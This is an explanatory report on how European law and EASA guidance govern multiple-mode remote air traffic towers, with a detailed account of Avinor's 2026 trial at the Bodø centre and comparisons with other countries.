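A European provider needs approval from its national aviation authority before it introduces multiple mode. To get approval, the provider must assess the safety of the change and show that the risk is acceptable. It also needs operators who are qualified at every airport they serve. Neither European law nor EASA's guidance limits how many airports one person may serve, or how many movements those airports may have. The authority decides each case separately, largely on evidence the provider supplies.

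### Binding law and guidance

The main binding rules are in Regulation (EU) 2017/373, which applies to both ordinary and remote towers. A provider that changes its equipment, procedures or staffing must identify the hazards, and the change must not create an unacceptable risk. The provider must also plan for breakdowns, protect its data, coordinate with the airports and make sure its staff are competent. Norway is outside the EU but takes part in EASA's system, so these rules also apply at Bodø.

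EASA adds two kinds of material to the regulation. Acceptable means of compliance describe one way to satisfy a rule, and a provider may use another if the authority agrees. Guidance material explains what the rules mean, and EASA's *Executive Director Decision 2023/005/R* (2023) classes it as non-binding. Almost everything EASA has published about multiple mode is guidance, so a provider that ignores it breaks no law but has to convince the authority in some other way.

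EASA first issued guidance on remote towers in July 2015 and replaced it in February 2019 and again in March 2023. The third version, Issue 3, was still the latest in January 2026, according to EASA's *Easy Access Rules for Guidance Material on Remote Aerodrome Air Traffic Services* (2026). EASA had therefore not revised its guidance when the Bodø trial began a month later.

### Why EASA chose guidance

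EASA aims for a remote service to be at least as safe as a local one. It argues that this needs no new law, because existing rules already cover both the service and any change to it. EASA's *Explanatory Note to Decision 2023/005/R* (2023) adds that providers and authorities find it easier to have all the advice in one document.

In EASA's *Comment-Response Document 2017-21* (2019), the Finnish authority and the British provider NATS welcomed the flexibility, and NATS did not want rules to hold back new uses of the technology. But a commenter for the Aero-Club of Switzerland, who also supported remote towers, objected that guidelines do not provide a stable legal basis.

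The European Transport Workers' Federation (ETF) objects more strongly, arguing in EASA's *Comment-Response Document (CRD) 2022-02* (2023) that countries may end up with different levels of safety and that multiple mode in particular needs binding rules. It also asks whether providers ignore parts of the guidance, a question EASA had not studied. EASA replied that guidance was sufficient for now and that it would consider stricter rules if necessary.

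EASA's choice is reasonable on traffic limits, since nobody knows what the right limit would be. But a binding rule could leave out traffic limits and require, for example, a second qualified person within reach whenever one operator serves two airports. That would address the unions' fear that managers will save on the staff needed to split the airports between two operators.

### EASA's advice on multiple mode

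EASA's general advice on multiple mode requires certainty that an operator will manage the workload and complexity. Strict certainty is impossible, because an emergency or an unannounced light aircraft can always add work. In practice, the provider has to define the conditions in which it will use multiple mode and give the authority enough evidence that doing so is safe.

#### Choosing and assessing the airports

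EASA advises providers choosing airports to consider traffic, weather, terrain, runway directions and whether the same operator also provides approach control, which means guiding aircraft before they reach the airport's own traffic. The right number of airports may change during the day.

Each airport needs its own safety assessment, and so does every combination that the provider intends to use. Three airports can form four combinations (AB, AC, BC and ABC). Four airports can form 11, as the Swedish Transport Agency pointed out in its comments to EASA. A centre with 14 airports, like Bodø, has 91 possible pairs and 364 groups of three.

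Many of these assessments would share most of their content, but fixed pairs still require fewer of them. Avinor's trial has only four combinations. With fixed pairs, however, a supervisor can't give an extra airport to whichever operator has little traffic unless the provider has assessed that combination too. Flexible centres like the one in the 2021 German simulation therefore need much more preparation than a centre with fixed pairs.

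EASA supplies a list of hazards from SESAR's safety work, such as a controller letting a departing aircraft onto an occupied runway. SESAR drew up the list for both single and multiple mode, and EASA expects providers to adapt it. For multiple mode, a provider would have to identify any new causes of each hazard. For example, a controller might let the aircraft onto the runway after looking at the wrong airport's picture, a mistake that can't happen in an ordinary tower.

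#### Testing the people as well as the equipment

EASA also asks for a human factors assessment, which examines whether people can do the job with the new equipment and procedures. It recommends that a specialist lead the assessment, that someone independent carry it out, and that it use the final system rather than a prototype. For multiple mode, the assessment should cover divided attention, confusion between views or voices, and the more complex procedures.

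The methods include workshops, simulations and shadow trials. EASA describes both passive shadow trials and active ones, in which the remote tower takes over while the ordinary tower stands by, as in the Irish trial.

#### Starting in single mode

EASA recommends that a provider first gain experience with one airport per operator. This lets operators learn to work from screens before they have to divide their attention between airports. It also makes it easier for the provider to tell whether a problem comes from the cameras or from adding a second airport. A provider may skip this step if its safety assessment supports that.

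This advice doesn't cover sequential operation, which Avinor used at Bodø before multiple mode. Sequential operation seems a sensible intermediate step, because operators get used to two sets of procedures while the provider still keeps the movements apart.

#### Procedures for overload and emergencies

The procedures for splitting airports, getting help and opening another position go into the operations manual once the provider has tested them and the authority has approved them. Providers also need clear procedures for emergencies.

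Approval makes it harder for a manager to relax the rules during a staff shortage. If the manual contains Avinor's criteria for stopping multiple mode, for example, a supervisor who ignores them departs from an approved procedure. Approval protects the operator only if the authority checks actual practice, perhaps by comparing traffic records with when the centre split its airports between controllers.

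#### One type of service at a time

The trials that EASA relies on combined either two airports with air traffic control or two with flight information service. EASA makes no recommendation about mixing the two services because it knows of no experience with this. It does not ban mixing them, but a provider that wanted to do so would have to produce its own evidence.

A person who serves both a controlled airport and one with only flight information service might, out of habit, say "cleared for take-off" at the one with only flight information service. The opposite mistake, reporting no known traffic at the controlled airport, would be worse if a pilot took the report as permission to take off.

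### What does "continuous watch" mean with two airports?

The strongest legal argument against multiple mode is the duty to watch the airport continuously. Controllers are supposed to control aircraft, vehicles and people continuously by watching them through a window or cameras, and also by using surveillance systems such as radar where these exist. Flight information officers have a similar duty to keep a continuous watch. Both duties are in the material accompanying Regulation 2017/373, not in the regulation itself.

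EASA says the operator maintains continuous awareness by scanning, and must be able to see any part of either airport as quickly as in an ordinary tower. In its view, nobody literally watches even one airport continuously, which means ordinary towers would also fail a literal requirement to do so. Suppose a car crosses the stop line without permission and drives 90 metres to the centre of the runway at 30 kilometres an hour, which takes about 11 seconds. An operator who looks at that spot once every 20 seconds has about a 54% chance of seeing the car before it gets there.

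But the same example shows that EASA's reading doesn't account for how often the operator looks at each runway. If a second airport doubles the interval between looks to 40 seconds, the chance of seeing the car in time falls to about 27%. The provider would still meet EASA's condition, because the picture was on the screen the whole time and the operator only had to look at it. Operators look at a runway more often when they expect an aircraft, and some systems highlight moving objects. Both would raise the figures, though looking more often helps less when both airports have an aircraft due.

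EASA's reading also sets no upper limit on the number of airports. An operator with ten airports on ten permanently visible panoramas could see any part of any of them without delay, but would hardly be aware of them all. In EASA's scheme, the limit has to come from the human factors assessment. The first ability on the assessment's list for multiple mode is keeping a continuous watch over every airport.

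The reading is therefore acceptable as law but incomplete as a safety test. A provider could complete it by setting a limit on how long operators may go without looking at each runway when an aircraft is near, then using eye tracking to check whether they stay within it. EASA doesn't ask providers to set such a limit.

### Endorsements and minimum hours

A unit endorsement is the entry on a controller's licence that permits work at a particular place. Controllers need one for each airport, even when several are on the same screens, because the acceptable means of compliance for controller licences treat each airport served from a remote centre as a separate unit.

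Controllers also have to work a minimum number of hours to keep an endorsement. EASA gives no figure but advises providers to set a separate minimum for each airport and another for work at the module as a whole. Controllers with several endorsements should not get easier requirements unless similar equipment or procedures at the airports justify them. The provider has to plan its roster so that every controller regularly works at each of their airports.

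This advice does not specify how to count an hour in multiple mode. Suppose the minimum is ten hours a month at each airport. If an hour with two airports counts in full for both, the controller needs ten hours at the desk. If it counts as half an hour for each, the controller needs 20. Hours are also a weak measure of practice at quiet airports. At an airport with 7,500 movements a year, a controller handles only about 13 movements in ten hours, and hours worked in summer include no snow clearing. It would be useful to add a minimum number of movements or regular simulator sessions.

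#### Three airports per controller

EASA based its figure of three airports per controller on a survey of how many endorsements people could hold at once, followed by discussions with controllers who held several and with their employers. In its explanatory note, EASA calls three a proposed maximum, which is somewhat firmer than the wording of the guidance itself. It expects that the number could rise as equipment and procedures become more alike.

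EASA's figure of three endorsements is not binding, but it affects staffing. With three endorsements, a controller can cover one pair of airports and one airport from a second pair, but not both pairs. In the Linköping study of five Swedish airports, the first roster for the busy October day assigned controllers to an average of 4.5 airports each. A centre that followed EASA's figure could not use that roster and would probably need more controllers or more handovers.

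These licensing rules do not apply directly to the flight information officers at Bodø. In 2023, EU law had no detailed rules on their qualifications, so each country set its own. The general duty to employ competent staff still applies, and EASA's advice on rosters for people who serve several airports covers officers as well as controllers.

#### Should multiple mode have its own endorsement?

Working at A and B together is harder than working at each alone, but two single endorsements don't show whether a controller can do it. In 2022, EASA asked whether licences should mention multiple mode, whether they should list each permitted combination, and whether an endorsement for a group of airports should cover every combination within it. The answers included these:

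| Organisation | Mention multiple mode? | List each combination? | Allow every combination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avinor | No | No | No |
| HungaroControl | Yes | Not necessary | Yes |
| ENAIRE (Spanish provider) | Not necessarily | No | Yes |
| Swedish Transport Agency | Yes | Not necessary | Decide locally |
| GdF (German air traffic union) | Yes | Yes | No |
| ETF | Yes | Yes | No |
| IATA (airlines) | Yes | Yes | No |
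| IFATCA | Yes | No | Yes |

The answers differ among controllers' organisations as well as between them and employers. IFATCA opposes multiple mode but would let a group endorsement cover every combination of airports, while the German union would limit it to combinations that have passed a safety assessment. Avinor, which was preparing to use multiple mode, wanted no mention of it on the licence.

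ENAIRE argues that a controller who can handle airports A, B and C together can also handle any two of them. This is true if the traffic at each airport stays the same. But a provider may allow more traffic when a module has fewer airports, as SESAR does with 20 movements an hour for two airports and 15 for three. Handling 15 movements an hour at three airports does not prove that a controller can handle 20 at two.

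The Swedish Transport Agency has the most practical proposal. A controller would first need an endorsement for each airport, then a single additional endorsement for multiple mode at the centre. Local rules would say which airports the centre may combine. The licence would show that the controller had trained for multiple mode, without listing all 11 possible combinations of four airports. The agency also warns that treating many airports as one bundle could lower standards at individual airports.

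EASA left the matter to a separate project on controller licences. Researchers have meanwhile begun to look for more flexible methods. *Using flexible controller validation methods to advance the endorsement practices* (2025), from Deep Blue in Italy and DLR, is a first survey of such methods for remote tower centres.

### Did EASA have enough evidence?

EASA wrote in March 2023 that there was already enough information to support guidance on introducing multiple mode safely, although nobody had yet put it into operation. EASA had written much the same in its draft of December 2017.

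Eurocontrol supported the earlier draft of the guidance overall but wrote that several aspects of remote service, especially multiple mode, still needed technical and operational validation. EASA replied that SESAR's concept for two low-density airports had completed the research stage and was ready for industrial development. It added that the later stages, deployment and operation, could only happen at particular sites, and that the providers there would benefit from having guidance first.

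This is a good argument for publishing guidance, since a provider needs advice before it starts a live trial, but it doesn't show that multiple mode is safe. A concept that has completed SESAR's research stage is ready for development, but its accident risk may not have been measured. EASA leaves the judgement about safety to the local safety assessment.

Critics also complain that EASA has not shown its evidence. IFATCA's committee could find no documents behind the 2017 statement. To prepare Issue 3, EASA had used a survey of 104 questions, which 36 organisations answered. The German union GdF asked EASA to publish the survey, and EASA replied that the results were an internal working document.

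The complaint is fair for the survey, which was the starting point for the figure of three endorsements, because outsiders can't check how many controllers with three airports answered or how busy those airports were. It is less fair for multiple mode as a whole. The guidance names the SESAR reports behind it and links to several, including the human factors assessment for two low-density airports and the report on the Irish trial. Readers can still disagree with EASA about what these reports prove.

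EASA also judged that the 339 comments on the draft of Issue 3 raised no major controversy. Most suggested small changes to the text. But the pilots' federation ECA wrote that remote towers could be less safe than ordinary ones, and Europe Air Sports doubted that multiple mode would work in an emergency. The Swedish Transport Agency wanted a more conservative approach until there was real experience.

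EASA dismissed ECA's claim because ECA gave no concrete support for it. That is a reasonable reply to a general statement, but the law puts the burden of proof on the provider, so an authority can refuse to approve multiple mode even if no critic has shown that it is dangerous.

### The rule on alternate airports

Only one binding rule deals directly with remote centres. It covers flights whose destination and alternate airport depend on the same centre, and it is in the European requirements for published airport information. EASA says that the rule doesn't belong there because it regulates airlines, and that the rule could prevent flights in areas where one centre serves every airport.

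ECA wants to move the rule to the regulation on airline operations, with an exception where there are adequate procedures for a failure. The French authority opposes a new rule for airlines because they might have to carry extra fuel on every flight to reach a more distant airport. It would rather make the centres reliable enough that flights don't have to change their plans.

Avinor suggests treating a remote centre like an area control centre, which also serves many airports and can also fail. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because a remote centre's failure leaves its airports without anyone who can see the runway and talk to the pilot. An airport with its own tower still has that person when an area control centre fails. In 2023, EASA said it intended to propose revising the rule.

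### ICAO, the United Kingdom and the United States

National authorities decide on multiple mode, because the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets worldwide standards, doesn't approve individual towers. ICAO amended its air traffic procedures in 2018 to cover remote service, but some of its older advice still assumes an ordinary tower. Its 1984 planning manual, for example, recommends a site near the centre of the manoeuvring area and a cabin high enough to see all of it. EASA notes that this advice may not be relevant to an airport with cameras in several places.

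IFATCA has asked EASA to stay in line with ICAO so that remote towers don't develop under two different systems. A single system would help controllers and pilots who work in several regions. However, worldwide agreement takes time, and rules written before anyone has much experience with multiple mode could set the wrong limits.

The United Kingdom kept Regulation 2017/373 in its own law when it left the EU, so British providers started with the same duty to assess changes. It left EASA at the end of 2020, before Issue 3 appeared, and the British regulator can follow that advice or write its own. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) spent several years evaluating a remote tower at Leesburg, Virginia. The tower closed in 2023 and had served only one airport, so the FAA gained experience with cameras but not with one controller watching two airports. This history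 doesn't show whether either regulator would approve multiple mode.

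## Where is it in live use, and what has that shown?

Norway is the only country known to have used camera-based multiple mode in daily service, and it did so as a trial. From 10 February 2026, one flight information officer at Bodø could serve two airports at once, in any of four fixed pairs. Avinor planned to end the trial in September but does not seem to have published any results. Remote towers in other countries mostly have a separate operator for each airport, often because the airports are busier or the centres are too small to gain much from sharing.

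### From Røst to Bodø

Avinor first considered remote towers in 2012, when it faced the cost of renewing ageing towers across its network. It decided on a programme in 2014 and awarded Kongsberg the contract in 2015. On 19 October 2019, Røst, on an island in Lofoten, became the first airport the Norwegian Civil Aviation Authority approved for remote service, according to Routes' *Stable Q3 for Avinor*. Kongsberg's *Successful first landing by passenger aircraft using Remote Towers in the Arctic* explains that the authority would give final approval only if the technology could be at least as safe as an ordinary tower.

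Vardø, Hasvik and Berlevåg followed in the autumn of 2020. In *Avinor's digital remote towers system*, Avinor's chief executive, Foss (2022), reported about 10,000 movements at the four airports and four "regularity issues" directly linked to the remote system. Regularity is the share of planned flights that take place. One problem in 2,500 movements suggests that the equipment worked reliably in a harsh climate. This rate is weak evidence of safety, because an officer can make a dangerous mistake without disrupting a flight.

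A new centre opened in Bodø in May 2022. Avinor added four airports that year and three more in early 2023. Orban (2025) reports in *Three more airports join World’s largest remote tower centre in Bodø, Norway* that Molde, Leknes and Sandnessjøen joined in April 2025 after a slight delay. That brought the total to 14 airports.

The move forced officers and their families to relocate, and small communities with few other jobs lost some of them. The savings estimates leave out these effects. Foss describes them as serious and says Avinor involved the unions early. But officers now work beside colleagues and can qualify for several airports.

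Multiple mode depends on staff qualifying for airports other than their own, which takes time. Duestad said in April 2025 that each airport's unit had moved to Bodø "as is". At that point, 30 of the centre's 58 employees had qualified for other airports, and others were still doing so.

Duestad's figures also give a rough idea of how much the centre had saved on staff before multiple mode. In spring 2022 it had 18 employees for four airports, or 4.5 each. Three years later it had about 4.1 per airport, 8% fewer. This is close to the earlier worked example, in which a shared centre needs four per airport in single mode and only 2.5 if it uses multiple mode all day. The comparison is loose, since the total may include managers and people in training, and three of the airports had only just joined the centre. But it suggests that bringing officers together had not by itself reduced their number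 much.

### Sequential operation and the missed dates

The authority approved sequential operation around the turn of 2023. *Avinor’s digital Remote Towers Centre moves step closer to multiple tower operations* (2023), an Avinor announcement, describes it as a step towards serving several airports at the same time. Officers responded well in the first few days. The centre had used sequential operation for three years when the multiple mode trial began.

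Avinor first aimed to introduce multiple mode in 2024. In April 2025, Duestad gave the start date as 29 April, but the trial began more than nine months after that date.

| Milestone | Planned | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| New centre in Bodø | Second half of 2020 | Opened in May 2022 |
| First 15 airports | End of 2023 | 14 in service by April 2025 |
| Multiple mode | 2024, then 29 April 2025 | Trial from 10 February 2026 |

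Software probably explains much of the first delay. Jan Gunnar Pedersen, who heads Avinor's air navigation business, told Kongsberg that developing the final version had been demanding. Avinor and its supplier had to agree in detail on how the software should support multiple mode. In May 2025 he said that the software was ready and that multiple mode would start as soon as the regulator gave final approval.

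Approval came only in 2026, and neither Avinor nor the authority seems to have publicly explained why it took so long. Other parts of the programme also ran late, so the delay does not show that the authority had found a particular danger. Avinor also still had work to do, and told investors it had spent the autumn of 2025 preparing the next step.

The authority also approved a narrower arrangement than Duestad had described in his talk, where one officer could serve up to three airports with no end date. It approved a temporary trial with two airports per officer, in four fixed combinations. This was a sensible compromise for a way of working with so little operational history. An open-ended approval would have relied on simulations and short exercises, and a refusal would have produced no better evidence.

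### The 2026 trial

In a circular dated 4 February 2026, six days before the trial began, Avinor told pilots to expect linked frequencies and airport names in messages about runways, but no other change in the service. Avinor also upgraded its systems, wrote new procedures and trained the officers before the trial.

The officers had long served all eight airports remotely before they combined them:

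| Pair | First airport remote since | Second airport remote since |
|---|---|---|
| Rørvik–Namsos | September 2022 | September 2022 |
| Mehamn–Hasvik | June 2022 | November 2020 |
| Vardø–Berlevåg | October 2020 | November 2020 |
| Røst–Svolvær | October 2019 | January 2023 |

Svolvær, the newest remote airport in the trial, already had three years of remote service, which fits EASA's advice to gain experience with one airport at a time first. The trial does not include the three airports that joined in 2025, or Røros, Sogndal and Førde, which have been remote about as long as Svolvær. Avinor has not said why it chose these pairs. Obvious considerations would be low traffic, similar procedures, and which officers already held both qualifications.

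#### When officers may combine two airports

Avinor announced "clear criteria and procedures" for switching multiple mode on and off in a press release, which ATC Network reprinted as *Avinor starts multiple airport operations trials*. The release does not list them, but they could include a maximum number of expected movements, limits on wind or visibility, a ban on multiple mode during snow clearing, or a requirement that a colleague be free.

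A total of hours in multiple mode is of little use without the criteria for separating a pair of airports and a count of overlapping movements. Suppose the criteria require officers to separate a pair whenever both airports expect an aircraft within the same ten minutes. Officers would then spend many hours in multiple mode but hardly ever handle two aircraft at once, and the trial would in effect test sequential operation from a shared desk. If they kept the pair together during most such moments, the same number of hours would be much stronger evidence.

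#### Who evaluates it

Avinor evaluates the trial continuously with the Norwegian authority and Widerøe, a regional airline. Widerøe's participation is useful because its pilots can notice problems that the officers don't, such as an unanswered call, confusion caused by a message for the other airport, or an officer sounding rushed. The authority can compare pilots' reports with the centre's records.

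Airline pilots share the frequency with air ambulance crews and pilots of light aircraft. According to Avinor, air ambulances make more than 30,000 movements a year in Norway, and hospitals in the north depend heavily on them. These flights can't follow a timetable, and a delay may harm the patient. Pilots of light aircraft are more likely than Widerøe's crews to be unfamiliar with linked frequencies. Avinor mentions neither group in its description of the evaluation, although it may have collected their views in other ways.

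Avinor also has no partner whose main task is to look for faults. The authority comes closest, but it approved the trial. An outside research group with access to the recordings could provide a more independent view, as DLR did in the simulations.

### How much simultaneous traffic could the trial produce?

Traffic at the trial airports may be well below the 5,000 to 10,000 movements a year that the SESAR Joint Undertaking gives for the centre. The 10,000 movements that Foss counted were at Røst, Vardø, Hasvik and Berlevåg, all in the trial. By April 2022, these four airports had used remote towers for a combined total of nearly seven years, so each averaged about 1,500 movements a year.

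The true figure for 2026 is probably higher, because the pandemic fell within that period and Foss gave a round number that may have been out of date. Still, half the airports in the trial may have fewer than 5,000 movements a year.

This greatly affects how often officers had to deal with two airports at once. The trial was planned to run for 233 days, from 10 February to 30 September. The table assumes that all four pairs were in multiple mode whenever they were open. As in the earlier calculation, it also assumes that movements come at random over a 16-hour day and that each needs ten minutes of attention.

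| Movements a year at each airport | Movements in the whole trial | Movements that begin while the other airport is active |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 7,700 | 320 |
| 5,000 | 25,500 | 3,400 |
| 10,000 | 51,100 | 12,700 |

Each pair of airports would have had an overlap about once every three days at 1,500 movements per airport, and nearly 14 times a day at 10,000. The lower traffic level would mainly test whether officers stay alert during long quiet periods, while the higher level would also test how they divide their attention.

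Even the lowest row has far more traffic than the Irish trial of 2016, which involved at most 500 aircraft. But a trial of that size would still provide little evidence about rare events. If it had no safety occurrence in 7,700 movements, the true rate could be as high as one in 2,600 movements, by the same 5% threshold as before. With 51,100 movements, it could be as high as one in 17,000. Minor slips, such as a wrong airport name that the officer corrects at once, should be common enough to count, and Avinor could compare their number with the number in recordings from single mode.

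The trial covered February and March, which are snowy, so officers probably had to handle flights alongside snow clearing. But it started after the darkest weeks of the year and was due to end before they returned. At Mehamn, on the far northern coast, the sun stays below the horizon for about two months around December. Confusing the two airports is one of the hazards on Duestad's list, and they are harder to tell apart on screen in the dark. Extending the trial through the winter would test that hazard when it is worst.

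### After September 2026

In late November 2026, Avinor still stated on its website that the trial "will run until the end of September". It had not posted an outcome there and does not seem to have published one elsewhere, so the hours worked in multiple mode, any incidents, and the officers' views remain unknown outside Avinor and its partners. It is also unclear whether the authority has extended the trial or approved permanent use.

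Two months have passed without a published result. An evaluation takes time and a decision on permanent approval takes longer, so this is not in itself a bad sign. But Avinor publicised the start as a historic milestone, so one might expect it to have announced a simple, favourable outcome by now.

Avinor's descriptions of the trial also differ in how permanent they make it sound. Avinor told pilots in a circular that multiple mode would "first" be introduced at these airports, which implies that others would follow, and gave no end date. Two weeks after the trial started, Avinor (2026) described multiple operations to investors simply as something it was now doing. Only the website mentions September. The descriptions probably differ because pilots need to know what they will hear on the radio, while investors want to know about progress.

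#### Safety and cost in the half-year report

Avinor's *Interim Financial Report Second Quarter and First Half 2026* (2026) is the closest thing to a published safety result. Avinor reported on 26 August that it had not contributed to any serious incident or accident in 2025 or 2026. This is reassuring about the worst outcomes, but it covers the whole company. Avinor also records an event only after a full investigation, so an incident in June that was still under investigation in August would not appear. The small mix-ups that multiple mode is most likely to cause would not appear either.

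The same report shows no sign of savings yet. Adjusted operating expenses for air navigation rose by 12.4% in the first half of 2026, to NOK 1,420 million, which Avinor attributes largely to modernisation projects and technological renewal. Multiple mode could still have saved money, because the figure includes services for aircraft en route across Norwegian airspace, and having a few fewer officers at Bodø would barely change it. Spending on training and system upgrades for the trial may also have come before any savings.

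#### Why Avinor will soon need an answer

Avinor's expansion plans make the decision more urgent. In February 2024, two years before the trial, its board decided to move control of six more airports to Bodø. Avinor plans to transfer them during 2026 and 2027 and add a new airport at Mo i Rana in spring 2027, which would bring the total to 21. The SESAR Joint Undertaking gives the planned total as 22.

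The centre has 16 working positions. If all 21 airports were open at once, it would need 17: one for each of the four existing pairs and one for each of the other 13 airports. It would need more to cover a failed module or an urgent split. Sequential operation doesn't solve this, because at Bodø the officer uses a separate module for each airport.

Avinor would therefore have to add positions, stagger opening hours, approve more pairs, or let an officer serve three airports. Adding positions would be the simplest way to stop the safety decision from depending on the expansion schedule. Otherwise, Avinor will have a strong reason to find multiple mode acceptable because it has already promised to move the airports, and the authority will have to judge the trial knowing that a refusal would disrupt the plan.

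Avinor plans to run some new digital towers locally instead of from the centre, namely those at Kirkenes and at the new Bodø airport, which is planned for 2029 or 2030. An airport can therefore use the technology to replace a tower's windows without being grouped with other airports.

### Was Avinor the first in the world?

In the press release on the trial, Avinor called itself the first in the world to implement multiple airport operations for digital towers, and the SESAR Joint Undertaking repeats this. The claim is true only in a fairly narrow sense, because in several places one person had already served two airports remotely.

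Avinor's 2014 exercise with Røst and Værøy is a weak precedent because the local staff were probably still in charge, although SESAR JU describes it as a live trial. The 2016 Irish trial is a stronger precedent because in some exercises a single controller in Dublin was responsible for real aircraft at both Cork and Shannon.

Japan has the longest history. Its remote flight information service dates from 1974, and one officer sometimes serves two small airports. The service falls outside EASA's definition of a remote tower, but the arrangement is much the same for pilots, who get information from a distant officer who may also be serving another airport.

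The Bodø operation seems to be the first to combine full camera views with regular daily service over several months. The 2014 and 2016 trials were a series of exercises, and the Irish provider kept qualified controllers in the local towers. EASA said in March 2023 that nobody had put multiple mode into operation, which supports Avinor's claim and implies that the Irish trial had not led to a permanent service in the seven years since.

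Suppliers use "first" even more freely. In May 2025, Kongsberg listed the "first operational multiple-airport control capability" among its global milestones, when the software was in place but no officer was allowed to use it for more than one airport at a time in service. Kongsberg also described a single controller managing up to three airports, but in the trial that followed, flight information officers handled two airports each. No provider is known to have put a controller, who issues clearances, in charge of two camera-based airports in daily service.

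### Why other countries mostly keep one airport per operator

Work on remote towers elsewhere has gone in a different direction, and Dubois notes that recent advances have focused on larger uses of the technology. A busy airport doesn't need to be combined with another to benefit from infrared cameras, better zoom, or a tower that can stand away from the runway, and its controllers have little spare time to share.

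#### Germany

The German provider DFS has controlled Saarbrücken from Leipzig, 450 kilometres away, since December 2018. In 2019 Frequentis, which supplied the system, called Saarbrücken the largest airport in the world under daily remote control, with more than 15,000 movements a year. DFS was preparing to add Erfurt at the time.

On the earlier assumptions, two airports with 15,000 movements each would both be active about 12% of the time, three times as often as two with 7,500. SESAR's figures would still allow the busier pair. The size of the centre may be a greater obstacle, because with only two or three airports, keeping a second controller free for splits could use up most of the saving. Bodø can spread its reserve over 14 airports.

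DFS remains open to the idea, since it ran one of SESAR's first exercises jointly with LFV and worked with Frequentis on a desk for several airports. The German controllers' union would allow only combinations of airports that have passed a safety assessment, which would not rule out a fixed pair like those in Norway.

#### Sweden

Sweden began remote tower service four years before Norway, and LFV, its air navigation provider, now has centres at Sundsvall and Stockholm. Sweden also has the best published research on how to combine airports, which helps explain why LFV might hesitate to give one controller several of them. Most pairs of the five airports in LFV's plans had clashing movements nearly every day, so avoiding every clash would have meant repeatedly splitting the airports between controllers.

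Two centres also give LFV less flexibility than one large centre would. A free controller in Stockholm can't sit down beside an overloaded colleague in Sundsvall. To take over one of the colleague's airports, the controller would need the right qualification and the Stockholm centre would need the right data links.

LFV's remote towers provide air traffic control, so the results from Bodø would not apply directly. If Avinor publishes the results of the Norwegian trial, they could still give the Swedish Transport Agency some of the real experience it wanted to see first. Meanwhile, LFV can save money in single mode by sharing staff and reserves between airports, which makes waiting less costly.

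#### Hungary

Hungary tested multiple mode more thoroughly than most countries, but HungaroControl does not seem to have introduced it for daily traffic. If it had, Avinor's claim in 2026 to be the first would be wrong.

A likely reason is that Hungary has few suitable airports. Budapest, the country's main airport, is far too busy for SESAR's pairs, and Pápa is a military airfield. That leaves Debrecen, which SESAR considers a candidate for a group of three but which would need quiet partners. The Hungarian trials helped to develop the method, but Hungary has less use for it than Norway, which has dozens of small airports similar enough in size and type to combine and didn't have to start with a busy capital.

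#### The United Kingdom and Ireland

The British provider NATS has controlled London City Airport from its centre at Swanwick, in Hampshire, since 2021, using cameras in place of a tower. The airport is busy, so its controllers have no long gaps between flights in which to handle another airport's traffic. NATS uses the technology differently from Avinor, and success at London City would not show that one controller could serve two quiet airports.

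NATS has welcomed EASA's flexible guidance, which leaves the option open but is not a plan.

In Ireland, Cork and Shannon together had several times the traffic of any pair at Bodø in 2016, and the exercises ran only in quiet hours. To save staff, the provider would have had to combine the airports at night or early in the morning and separate them for the day, with two handovers every day for a few hours of shared work.

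#### Canada, the United States and Åland

Other countries are still introducing remote towers. NAV CANADA, the Canadian provider, has a framework agreement for digital towers with Kongsberg, which calls the Canadian programme the most comprehensive in the world. The agreement does not commit Canada to having one controller serve several airports.

AIN's *First Digital Towers in U.S. Now Online, More Approved* (2026) reports that remote towers began serving two U.S. airports in November 2026. One is in Alaska and the other in Florida, and they are the first of seven planned sites, according to Aviation Week's *FAA Activates First Digital Towers In Alaska, Florida* (2026). The FAA has only just reached the stage that Norway reached at Røst in 2019. Norway took more than six years to get from there to multiple mode, but the FAA could move faster by learning from the Norwegian trial.

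Alaska would be a natural place to consider multiple remote tower operations later because, like northern Norway, it has many remote communities that depend on aviation. But unscheduled flights by small aircraft are common there, which would make controllers' work more demanding and harder to forecast.

Mariehamn, the airport of the Åland Islands in Finland, is closer in size to the Norwegian case. Henriksson (2026), in *Avtalet tecknat för fjärrstyrd flygledning*, reports that the parties signed an agreement in June 2026 to run its air traffic control remotely. The current controllers will keep their jobs but must be prepared to move. The agreement does not settle whether they will later serve another airport from the same desk.
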